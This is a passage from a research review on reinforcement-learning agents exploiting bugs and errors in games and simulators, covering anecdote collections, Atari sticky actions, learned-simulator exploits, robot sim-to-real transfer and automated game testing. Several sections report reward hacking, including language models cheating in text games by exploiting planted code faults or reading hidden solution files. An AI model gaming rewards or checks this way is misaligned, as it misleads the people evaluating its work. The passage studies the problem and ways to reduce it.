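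They count 16 of the 26 as new, but mostly the accounts are new rather than the events. One of the 16 concerns CycleGAN, a system that turned aerial photographs into maps and hid details of each photograph in faint patterns on the map so that it could restore the original later. Chu and colleagues had published that finding in 2017, and it was already on Krakovna's list. Another is a new recollection of AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, from someone who watched the match. The new material on StarCraft II, however, includes firsthand statements about how the researchers discovered their mistake, which published results often leave out.

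### What the collections establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can exploit a bug its designers had not noticed, and the collections contain many such cases. Agents have exploited bugs in every layer of the software, including game programs, physics engines, wrappers and reward checks. A team that has tested its physics engine thoroughly therefore still has reason to inspect the few lines of code that detect success.

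There is good evidence that the same kinds of exploit recur under different methods, though some of it is weaker than it looks. Dharna and colleagues point to a simulated humanoid trained by Batra and colleagues, who removed the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls. The robot dropped to the ground and slid along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the floor, much like the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows. Dharna and colleagues conclude that creativity and mischief are "the rule and not the exception for AI agents". But neither gait needed a bug, and both searches were designed to find gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, so it is less surprising that both found one with almost none.

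Contact errors are a better example. Evolved creatures exploited them in the 1990s, soft robots did so in 2013, and hide-and-seek agents trained with gradient-based methods did so in 2019. The teams, engines and learning methods all differed.

The three collections are not independent, however. At least 14 of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* credit *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, and at least six of the 26 anecdotes in Dharna and colleagues' paper were already on that list. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organize both papers, and Krakovna is a coauthor of the later one. Together, the collections have 120 items but only around 100 separate cases.

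Retelling also preserves mistakes. The 2024 copy of the list still attributes the Montezuma key to a flaw in the emulator, although it notes that the key may be an intentional feature. It also gives the first explanation of the Coily trick in Q\*bert, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues corrected later in 2018. Anyone who relies on an entry should check the latest account by the people who ran the experiment.

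### Why they cannot give a rate

None of the collections shows how often agents exploit bugs, because nobody counted the training runs in which they did not. Let N be the number of experiments that researchers have run, p the share in which an agent exploits a bug, d the chance that someone notices, and s the chance that a noticed case ends up in a collection. The expected number of collected cases is

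A = N · p · d · s

Only A is known. Suppose that A is 100, researchers have run 100,000 experiments, and they notice half of all exploits. If one noticed case in 100 reaches a collection, p is 20 percent. If one in ten does, p is 2 percent, or 0.2 percent with a million experiments. These inputs are invented, but the collections don't rule any of them out. The 90 submissions behind *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* do not help much, since they are stories that people sent in, not a count of experiments.

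Even the direction of the bias is unclear. The calls were for surprises and the editors kept the best ones, which may make exploits look more typical than they are. But exploits that nobody notices go unreported, and this is most likely when they raise a score by a believable amount. The StarCraft II team at first took its rising rewards for progress, and a less careful team might have reported the 40 percent success rate in NetHack as a breakthrough.

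Comparisons between methods or periods have the same weakness. Evolutionary algorithms dominate *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* because its organizers wrote to people who use them. A fall in reports over time could mean that environments had improved, or that researchers no longer found such behavior surprising. The organizers also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once one knows it, and ask readers to make allowances for the original experimenters.

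Anecdotes are also poor evidence about causes. Klissarov and colleagues' suggestion that deeper exploration led Motif to the yellow mold is speculation about one method on one task, though it may be right. The Minecraft case is stronger evidence because two networks faced the same glitch and only one was misled by it. To estimate a rate or test a cause, researchers would have to choose the environments and the number of runs in advance and inspect every run, including those with unremarkable scores.

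## Experiments that vary randomness, simulator accuracy and agent capability

Some researchers have tested causes by changing one part of a setup and measuring how agents' scores change. Few of them set out to count bug exploits, so their results need some interpretation. But these experiments provide better evidence about causes than anecdotes do, because similar agents ran with and without the change.

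### Memorized games and sticky actions

Early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment were deterministic, so an agent could score well by finding one good sequence of joystick actions and repeating it, without using the screen. To show how well this could work, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit the determinism.

The Brute stores its past games as a tree. Each node is the full history of actions and observations since the start of the game. In a deterministic game, the same action after the same history always gives the same result, so the Brute needs to try it only once. It works backward from the ends of the branches to find the sequence with the highest total reward, then replays that sequence, occasionally inserting a random action in search of a better one. It can't apply what it learns on one branch to a similar screen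 on another. Even so, in an earlier evaluation it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions" to the software. At each time step, the emulator repeats the last action it carried out instead of the agent's new choice, with a fixed probability ς, usually 0.25. A new action therefore takes effect at once 75 percent of the time, one step late 19 percent of the time, and two or more steps late 6 percent of the time. A sequence with n changes of action runs exactly as planned with probability 0.75ⁿ, which is 5.6 percent for ten changes and less than one in a million for fifty.

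Unlike a memorized sequence, a policy that responds to the screen can correct for a late move. Sticky actions also disrupt play less than replacing some of the agent's choices with random ones. In Q\*bert, one random hop can send the character off the pyramid, but an agent with sticky actions can release the joystick before the character reaches the edge.

The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of training, with and without sticky actions. Sarsa is an older learning method, used here with hand-designed features of the screen, and DQN is the neural-network method from the Q\*bert comparison. Each agent trained for 50 million frames.

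| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62 percent of its score in every game and 96 percent in Asterix, where it had been the best of the three. DQN never lost more than 11 percent. Since only ς changed, the randomness must have caused these losses. But the experiment doesn't show exactly how, because the Brute also trained with sticky actions. It may have failed to replay good sequences, or failed to find them in the first place, since the same history rarely occurs twice in a random game.

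Hausknecht and Stone (2015) came closer to separating the two, in an experiment that Machado and colleagues reproduce. They evolved some agents in deterministic games and others in games with small random disturbances, then tested both groups on 61 games with increasing randomness. The agents from the deterministic games did better with no randomness but much worse with a little.

Neither experiment counted bugs, but Machado and colleagues objected to randomizing only the start of a game partly because an agent can still exploit a bug with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Their example is Q\*bert, for which they cite a personal communication from the researcher Ziyu Wang. Their paper appeared in 2017, before the Freiburg study, so at least one person already knew that agents could exploit bugs in that game, though the paper does not identify the bugs. The Freiburg policy faced only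 random starts, and its glitch worked in 8 of 30 games.

Sticky actions might not have prevented that glitch. If it depends on the timing of a single jump, the jump would still happen on time in three out of four attempts, as long as the policy could get into position by reacting to the screen. Sticky actions mainly prevent exploits that need a long, exact sequence of actions. They offer little protection against a fault that works at any moment, such as box surfing. In hide-and-seek, reducing randomization kept agents from finding all six strategies.

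Sticky actions are now common in Atari research, but researchers use them in different ways. They are the default in *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024). *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses them in 57 games, lets the agent choose from all the joystick actions, and ends an episode only when the game is over. According to that paper, most research with sticky actions still makes learning easier by limiting the agent to the actions that matter in each game. In *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025), agents trained in the deterministic game and were tested with sticky actions only at the end. Such a test can reveal that an agent has memorized a sequence of actions, but it doesn't prevent the agent from doing so during training.

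### Doom inside a neural network

A learned simulator is a neural network trained to predict how an environment responds, which researchers then use in place of the environment. It has no programming bugs in its rules, but its predictions are sometimes wrong. The agents that learned to cartwheel used such predictions to plan their actions in MuJoCo. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulator of the video game Doom.

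In the level Ha and Schmidhuber used, monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to use the agent's action and the game so far to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolution strategy then trained a small controller with 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in the game predicted by the second network.

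In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some games, kept the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. The real game doesn't allow this. The reward was still correct for the simulated game, since the agent did survive there.

Ha and Schmidhuber point out that a learned simulator is usually wrong in situations far from its training data, and that an agent can earn reward by entering those situations. They also gave the controller access to the second network's internal state, which they compare to letting a player read the game engine's memory. That access may have made the exploit easier to find, but they don't report training a Doom agent without it.

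To make exploitation harder, they varied a setting called temperature, written τ. The second network outputs probabilities for several possible futures, and the simulator picks one at random. The usual way to apply a temperature is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the network gives a monster a 10 percent chance of firing and a 90 percent chance of waiting. The chance of firing stays at 10 percent at τ = 1 and rises to about 16 percent at τ = 1.3. It falls to 1.2 percent at τ = 0.5 and to about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1.

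The table shows the mean and standard deviation of survival time for agents trained at different temperatures. Each score in the real game comes from 100 games.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
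| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents played almost perfectly in the simulator but very poorly in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber write that the agent trained at the lowest temperature did worse than random play, but the gap was only 17 steps and could easily be due to chance. Scores in the real game rose with temperature up to 1.15, where the agent survived longer in the real game than in the simulator.

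The temperature changed several things at once, so the table does not measure exploitation alone. At τ = 0.1, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. That agent didn't need to find an exploit, and it failed in the real game because it had never had to dodge. Raising the temperature made the simulator's false predictions harder to exploit, but it also made the monsters fire again, which made the simulated game harder. Ha and Schmidhuber could have separated these effects by comparing how often the monsters fired at a trained agent and at a random one in the same simulator. They also report only one result per temperature, and they had to test agents in the real game to find out that 1.15 worked best.

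### Better predictions and worse policies

Learned simulators have since become much larger, and agents still exploit them. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a simulator with 1.4 billion parameters on 16.5 hours of recordings from a humanoid robot. The task was to lift a box by its handle. One policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose, and the simulated box teleported into the hand. In another exploit, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved toward it as if pulled by an "invisible force".

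The team ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and trained the simulator further on recordings of what happened. They repeated this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data. The final policy lifted the real box in eight out of ten attempts. They report no comparison with 4.4 hours of ordinary recordings, so it is unclear how much the targeted data helped. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) turns a similar idea into a training objective. One player improves the simulator while an opponent looks for the policy whose return differs most between the simulator and the real world.

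Amigo and colleagues also varied the simulator's accuracy by replacing the large simulator with a smaller, less accurate one. The resulting policies failed every attempt on three real robots, while policies from the more accurate simulators succeeded in eight or nine attempts out of ten. The smaller simulator also had a different design, and the team does not report how many of the failed policies relied on an exploit. Some may have failed because they learned too little.

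Greater simulator accuracy doesn't always help, at least when researchers measure it over a few steps. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt a published simulator of a four-legged robot and tested policies from it in a hand-built MuJoCo model. Policies from three rebuilt versions had imagined returns of between 3.79 and 5.13, but fell over in every MuJoCo episode. A policy from the original released version had an imagined return of 2.07 and fell in only 10 percent of episodes, although two later policies from that version fell in 37 percent on average.

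The rebuilt simulators were trained on 200 seconds of recorded walking in which the robot never fell. They predicted a fall in at most 0.2 percent of simulated episodes, so a policy that would have made a physical robot fall could keep collecting reward. Singh describes this as reinforcement learning finding the region where the simulator's errors favor the policy.

In a more controlled experiment, Singh trained the released simulator further on data from the MuJoCo model, saving copies along the way. All 18 copies Singh tested predicted the robot's movement more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them no longer produced policies that could walk. Only two of the copies were more accurate 100 steps ahead, the number of imagined steps used for each policy update.

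Running a policy already known to walk inside each simulator copy was a more useful check. Ranking the copies by how well this policy followed its commands gave an order similar to ranking them by how well the policies trained in them later walked, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Ranking them by prediction error one or eight steps ahead partly reversed that order. This may be because prediction errors are measured along recorded movements, while a policy in training reaches other states. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits.

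Singh's experiment starts from the same simulator each time and varies how much further training it receives. That training improves short-range accuracy but also moves the simulator away from the version in which the known policy learned to walk, and either change could explain the results. The study covers one robot with one gait, and the test environment is a simulation. In another simulator, built from scratch, a policy failed without exploiting false movement. It learned to end each imagined episode immediately because a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed the reward for walking.

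*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why good predictions are not enough. It calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the simulator ranks in the wrong order:

J_real(π) > J_real(π′), but J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

The paper proves that if the agent can vary its policy continuously, such a pair exists for almost any imperfect simulator. The exceptions are simulators that rank every policy exactly as the real environment does, and cases in which every policy earns the same return. The proof doesn't show that training will find the pair, or that the difference is large enough to matter.

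A second result limits the size of the mistake. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then no two policies can be in the wrong order by more than ε in both worlds if

1 / (1 − γ) < √(ε / δ)

With γ = 0.99, the left side is 100, which is also the highest possible return. Ruling out reversals of more than 5 points requires the simulator's probabilities to be accurate to within 0.0005 for every state and action. Extending the horizon tenfold makes the requirement a hundred times stricter. This guarantee covers the worst case in environments with finitely many states, so a less accurate simulator may still work well. It fits Singh's finding that small errors over a few steps do not guarantee a policy that works.

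### Larger networks, longer training and finer control

A more capable agent might be better at finding faults, or it might need them less. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this with flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic and the blood glucose of a patient with diabetes, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a flawed reward and evaluated it on a second reward that they treated as the true goal. They tested nine pairs of rewards and varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

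As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these the fall was sudden, because the agent switched to a different kind of behavior at a certain network size. For example, one agent controlled cars joining a highway, where the true goal was a short average commute but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

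Pan and colleagues tested other kinds of capability, each in one environment. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the agent's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the flawed reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, more virus testing gave the agent better information, but its true reward fell slightly.

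These comparisons change one factor at a time, but the results depend on which reward counts as the true one. In the glucose task, the "flawed" reward measured the patient's health risk and the "true" reward measured the cost of treatment. The larger network lowered the risk but used more insulin, so it counted as misaligned, even though many patients would prefer its treatment. The other four cases are more convincing. Network size is also an imperfect measure of capability, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, because larger networks do not always produce better agents.

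The flaws in this study were in the rewards rather than the game code, so its results apply to bugs only by analogy. The analogy works well for bugs that take skill to reach, but poorly for bugs that are easier to exploit than the intended task is to learn. For example, StarCraft II agents could leave the battlefield without learning to fight, and in Minecraft only the network with less crafting practice came to rely on phantom items. Greater capability could therefore make exploits more or less common, depending on whether the exploit or the intended task is harder to learn.

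Pan and colleagues found one real bug. When they rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, some agents found a fault that halted the plane at the start of a level. The game kept running, so these agents earned reward for surviving without flying. The paper does not report how many agents did this or how large their networks were, which would have tested the question directly.

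Later studies of language models give mixed results on model size. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak automatic grader. All three started out receiving undeserved credit at a rate of about 39 percent, and the rate rose by about 25 percentage points during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that larger models and those specialized in coding were more vulnerable, but it gives results only for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Differences in their earlier training could easily matter more than such a small difference in size.

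In the closest test of actual bugs, *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted faults in the code of text-based games. Language models played the games and could open files, including the faulty source code, while a program detected any use of the fault. Each trial consisted of three games in a row, and twelve models exploited the planted bug in an average of 34.8 percent of trials.

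Models that won more often without cheating were not more likely to exploit the bug. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the exploit rate and the share of games won without cheating is about −0.35, calculated from the published percentages. With so few models, this is compatible with no relationship. The win rate is also an imperfect measure of skill because it leaves out the games in which a model cheated, and those may have been the hardest.

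Roth and colleagues then kept the model fixed and changed the difficulty, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Most models cheated more as the games became harder. In these runs they could also open a hidden file with the solution, so the increase may not have come from bug exploits. The result still supports the idea that an agent's skill relative to the task matters more than its overall skill. But these models could find the fault by reading the code, while an Atari agent has to trigger a bug by chance before training can reinforce exploiting it. Few experiments have tested how capability affects whether such agents find bugs.

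## Searching for bugs on purpose, and training robots in flawed simulators

Game studios and robotics laboratories both routinely deal with exploits. Studios want agents to find bugs before players do, whereas roboticists want policies that do not rely on the simulator's flaws, because those flaws will be absent when the policy runs on a physical robot.

### Agents as game testers

Game testers look for gaps in walls, places where players get stuck, and tactics that win too easily. Studios have long automated part of this work with scripted agents. These agents often follow a navigation mesh, a premade map of walkable surfaces, so they tend to miss faults outside it.

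*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) compared a scripted agent with agents trained by PPO. The team, from the game publisher Electronic Arts, built small levels like those of a first-person shooter and planted faults in them. In one level, a wall lacked its collision mesh, the invisible shape that stops a player from walking through. The trained agents received a reward for moving toward a goal and an equal penalty for moving away. They learned to walk through the wall, while the scripted agent followed its map around it.

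Another level had five areas that trapped anyone who entered. The team found all five by plotting where the agents were when their training episodes timed out.

These results show that the method can find such faults, but not how many it would find in a commercial game. The agents took 88 million frames to reach 80 percent of the maximum reward in the level with the faulty wall. Bergdahl and colleagues calculate that their system played as fast as 3,000 people, but they didn't measure how long human testers would need to find the same faults.

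### Why a high score reveals only profitable bugs

The hole in the wall gave agents a shortcut to their reward, so training reinforced using it. The traps stopped agents from earning more, so training would teach them to avoid the traps. The team could find the traps because it recorded where agents ended up during training, not just what the final policy did. Early in training, agents spread evenly over the level with the faulty wall, but fully trained agents kept close to the shortest path. A missing texture doesn't affect reward, so an agent that maximizes reward has no reason to look for one.

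Agents also tend to settle on one bug that earns reward and ignore the rest. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*. At Electronic Arts, they tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Their agent controlled one skater and earned reward for goals, with smaller rewards for moving the puck closer and taking promising shots. It could act only every fifth frame, so that human players could copy its tactics. Twenty separate training runs produced only two tactics, a snapshot from the left in nine runs and a backhand from the right in eleven. Developers would probably have had to fix both before another run found anything new.

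The team's method, RAID, changes the reward instead of the game. After each run, it records the average position and most common type of shot over 100 goals. Later agents get no reward for a goal scored with the same type of shot from within two metres of that position. In the longer of two experiments, 30 runs took 48 hours and produced 19 tactics that scored at least 10 percent of the time, the team's threshold.

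Six of the tactics RAID found matched exploits that human testers had discovered in sessions lasting hours. The agents played an outdated version of the game that still contained these exploits. The study therefore shows that agents can find the same kinds of exploits as people, but it reports neither new exploits nor how many of the human testers' finds the agents missed. Experts had to review the tactics because RAID cannot distinguish an exploit from good hockey.

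Some agents surprised the team by scoring without shooting the puck. The software for finding gaps in the game recorded a tactic only when the agent took a shot, so at first it couldn't exclude these goals from later rewards.

RAID is also unreliable for confirming repairs. The two experiments found partly different tactics, so a new search may miss an exploit by chance. If a tactic turns up in 70 percent of searches, one search has a 30 percent chance of missing it even if nobody has fixed it. Three searches would reduce that chance to 2.7 percent, but at 14 hours for a search of ten runs, they would take almost two days. Replaying the old policy is unreliable too, because any small change in the goalie's behavior can make the policy fail, so testers still have to try the tactic themselves.

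### Rewarding coverage instead of score

To find bugs that don't raise an agent's score, researchers can reward it for coverage, meaning how much of the game it visits. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues rewarded agents for the novelty of their actions. The agents learned to reach the different areas of a complex 3D map where earlier exploration methods had done poorly.

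Automated testing needs a rule, which testers call an oracle, to recognize a bug when an agent reaches one. An oracle might flag a crash, or a character that has not moved for a minute. Wuji, a 2019 system, combined evolutionary search with reinforcement learning to balance progress through a game against exploration. Its designers derived four oracles from 1,349 real bugs. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Wuji found three new bugs in tests that included two commercial combat games, and the developers confirmed them.

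An agent can visit a whole map and still leave much of the game's code untested. *CA2* (Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same game state can trigger different functions depending on what the player does next. The paper's agent, developed at McGill University and the game company Ubisoft, receives information about which functions the game is calling and tries to reach a chosen one. It learned from recordings of human play in two small games, with 24 and 94 possible target functions. It did consistently better than similar agents without this information, though running a function does not guarantee that a bug in it will show.

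Newer systems use language models and need no training on the game. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested one called TITAN in two commercial online role-playing games. TITAN receives a quest to complete instead of a score to maximize, tracks what it has covered, and looks for crashes, slowdowns and quests that cannot be finished. It completed 95 percent of the test tasks and found 15 bugs, compared with 82 percent and 9 bugs for the best earlier automated methods. Four of the bugs it found during the study were previously unknown, and eight game-testing pipelines now use it.

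*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes a similar tester at Riot Games called Buddy. When a result in the game differs from the expected one, Buddy files a report listing both. It can also turn a successful playthrough into a script that repeats the quest without a language model. Developers can run the script cheaply after each update to check that players can still finish the quest. The script tests only one working route, so it would not reveal a new shortcut.

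### Why a real robot exposes an exploit

A robot policy trained in a simulator faces a test on a real robot, which a game-playing agent normally does not. If the policy gains speed from a contact error in the simulator, the same movements will not give a real robot that speed. A large drop in performance can therefore be a sign of an exploit, but it does not prove one, because delays, noisy sensors and worn gears also make robots perform worse. Researchers can distinguish an exploit from these other causes by removing the suspected error from the simulator and testing the policy again.

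Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, did this for robots that have to reach a given point in a building. In their simulator, Habitat, a robot that hit a wall slid along it. Many simulators and games allow sliding because it makes control smoother for people. The agents learned to push into walls and slide around corners. Their score depended on path length, which Habitat measured as a straight line between the start and end of each move. That line could pass through a wall, so a slide counted as shorter than it was. The real robot stopped when it touched something.

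The team scanned a laboratory room and tested nine policies both there and in a simulated copy. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success in the real room varied widely. The correlation between the two success rates was only 0.18. The researchers then tried different simulator settings and got the best match, a correlation of 0.844, by switching off sliding and simulated motor noise. That figure is probably optimistic, because they chose the settings using the same nine policies.

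Kadian and colleagues write that sliding policies "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their own results are less dramatic. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success with path efficiency, the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 in the real room, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. Only the second group had trained with motor noise, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding. Tests in a larger set of simulated buildings gave better evidence of reliance on sliding. Turning it off there lowered the average score by 0.27 for the policies trained with sliding and by 0.17 for those trained without it.

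### What domain randomization can and cannot fix

Domain randomization trains a policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different physical values. If ξ stands for one set of values, such as a particular friction, mass and delay, training tries to maximize

J_DR(π) = E_ξ [ J(π, ξ) ]

where J(π, ξ) is the expected return in that version and E_ξ is the average over all versions. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, used a typical range of variation in one of their training setups. They multiplied ground friction and the masses of the robot's parts by factors between 0.6 and 1.4, and delayed its actions by up to 10 milliseconds.

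Suppose that ordinary walking earns a reward of 50 in every version of the simulator, while an exploit earns 100 at one level of friction and nothing at any other. In a simulator fixed at that level, the exploit earns more than walking. If only one version in ten has that friction, the exploit averages 10, so walking earns more. But an agent that can sense the friction could use the exploit where it works and walk everywhere else, for an average of 55. If the exploit works at every level of friction, it still averages 100, and randomizing the friction does not discourage it.

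Randomization often helps. *GzDRL* (2026) trained policies to balance a pendulum on a simulated drone, varying properties such as mass and motor response by up to 10 percent. In 1,000 test episodes with varied physics, the policy trained with randomization scored 643 on average, compared with 440 for one trained with fixed values. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found that policies trained without randomization made the real bicycle vibrate strongly and fall at once, although one had stayed upright in simulation about as well as the others. The weaker policies in both studies may just have been too sensitive to small differences, and neither study shows that they were exploiting a bug.

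A robotic fish shows what happens when every version shares the same error. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained its controller in MuJoCo with a simple model of water. In that model, thrust depends on the speed of the tail at each instant:

thrust ∝ (A · 2πf)²

Here A is the size of the stroke and f is the number of strokes per second. In the model, a 30-degree stroke once per second gives the same thrust as a 3-degree flutter 10 times per second. The model leaves out the swirls and inertia of real water. When a policy could command the motor directly, it settled on the fast flutter, where nobody had checked the model against measurements.

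The team also varied the model's fluid coefficients by up to 20 percent during training. This changes the strength of the thrust, but the two strokes still produce the same thrust as each other because the formula depends only on A times f in every version. The researchers instead limited the controller's tail-beat frequency to the range they had measured. The resulting policy worked on the real fish without further training, coming within 5 centimetres of 11 out of 22 fixed targets when undisturbed. They never tried the fluttering policy on the fish, so they could not confirm that it would have failed.

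Cha and colleagues explain the limit more generally. Changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding extra torques to the robot's joints, but the simulator's equations restrict which torques are possible. If the equations treat a joint as perfectly rigid, for example, no choice of mass or friction will make it springy. They instead add torques from a small neural network that gets new random weights in every episode. Because these torques depend on the robot's state, they can imitate effects that the equations leave out.

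They tested the idea on a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall. Policies from both methods worked on an ordinary laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat, every policy trained with standard randomization fell, while every policy trained with the network's torques kept walking. The network only has to make the policy cope with a wide enough range of unexpected forces, which it can do without reproducing the physics of a mat.

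### Discounting episodes with impossible overlaps

When researchers know which error an agent might exploit, they can stop rewarding the agent for exploiting it. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did this for robot assembly, where a robot has to fit pegs into holes, gears onto shafts and plugs into sockets. Simulated parts can sink into each other by more than the 0.5 to 0.6 millimetre gap between a peg and its hole, so a policy might learn to push a peg partly through the side of a hole.

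Their method measures the overlap in each training episode. The program places 1,000 points on and inside the plug and finds the greatest depth, d, that any of them reaches inside the solid part of the socket. If d is more than 1 millimetre, the episode's return does not count toward the policy update. Otherwise, the program multiplies the return by

w = 1 − tanh(d / ε)

where ε sets how quickly the weight falls. If ε were 1 millimetre, an overlap of 0.1 millimetres would leave 90 percent of the return and an overlap of 0.5 millimetres would leave 54 percent. The method discounts the whole episode, even if the parts overlapped for only a moment.

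In simulation, policies trained this way inserted the peg in 84.9 to 87.6 percent of trials, depending on how much overlap the researchers allowed when counting a success. Policies trained without the method, or with only the cutoff or only the weighting, succeeded in less than 40 percent.

The unprotected policies did badly even when the researchers counted successes with any amount of overlap, so they were not completing the task by pushing pegs through walls. One possible explanation is that a peg stuck inside a wall is close to its target, so it earns partial reward for alignment and training stalls there. Tang and colleagues did not test this.

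The policies then ran on a real robot arm without further training. They completed 100 of 120 insertions (83.3 percent), and 107 of 120 (89.2 percent) when the robot also had to find, pick up and move the part. Most failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole. The real-robot tests did not include policies trained without the overlap penalty, so they do not show how much the penalty contributed. The robot also used a method that corrects for friction by accumulating the policy's commands over time.

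Later systems have built on this work. *AutoMate* (2024) applied IndustReal's transfer methods to parts of many shapes. *FORGE* (2024) added randomized physics and a limit on force, which let robots search safely for a hole when their estimate of its position was off by up to 5 millimetres. *ConCent* (2026) extracts the contacts that matter from a real demonstration and uses them to constrain the simulation and the reward.

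Some researchers let the robot correct the simulator's errors through practice. Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *SPARR*, chose ten assembly tasks on which policies succeeded more than 99 percent of the time in simulation but did much worse on real parts. The team trained a second network on the real robot for half an hour, using camera images to adjust the original policy's actions. This raised success to between 95 and 100 percent without human help during training. Training only in simulation has improved too. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports 95 percent success across eight real insertion tasks that its policy had not trained on. Its policies also handled gaps as small as 0.02 millimetres, about a twenty-fifth of IndustReal's.

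### The costs of preventing exploits

Fixing bugs one at a time requires people to notice each one, and the agent may then exploit another. Restricting the agent's actions can prevent several exploits at once, but it also rules out useful movements. The robotic fish, for example, missed all four targets in one zone to its side and rear because its controller could not turn tightly enough for the pool.

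More accurate physics takes more computation. Reducing the time step from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds requires ten times as many steps. Simulating water flow around a fish in detail can take hours for each policy, as Maloney and colleagues note. Simulating two complex assembly parts may require 1,000 to 10,000 contact points. Accuracy can also tie a laboratory to one simulator. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper on humanoid robots, points out that physical values fitted in one simulator may not work in another. It also argues that imposing too many real-world constraints during training makes it harder for agents to explore.

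Too much randomization can make a robot overcautious. A policy that has to work on both ice and rubber may take short, slow steps on an ordinary floor. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that excessive variation can reduce precision or make a task unnecessarily hard to learn. Tang and colleagues avoided randomizing the physics in IndustReal, partly because they already had good estimates of it.

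Randomization does not always cause this loss. In simulation, the bicycle policy trained with randomization was slightly faster than the one trained without it. The robotics text recommends measuring the important physical values first, randomizing only those that remain uncertain, and testing the policy on values not used in training. This test can show that a policy depends on the training range, but researchers still need a different simulator or a real robot to find an error shared by every randomized version of the simulator.

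## What exploiting a bug shows when the reward is computed correctly

It is hard to train an agent not to exploit an error shared by every version of a simulator, because the agent learns only from the environments it trains in. This follows from the definition of return and explains bug exploits without assuming anything about what the agent wants. Researchers still variously describe the cases as badly specified tasks, faulty environments, clever solutions, or products of the way training searches for policies.

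### Why training favors a profitable bug

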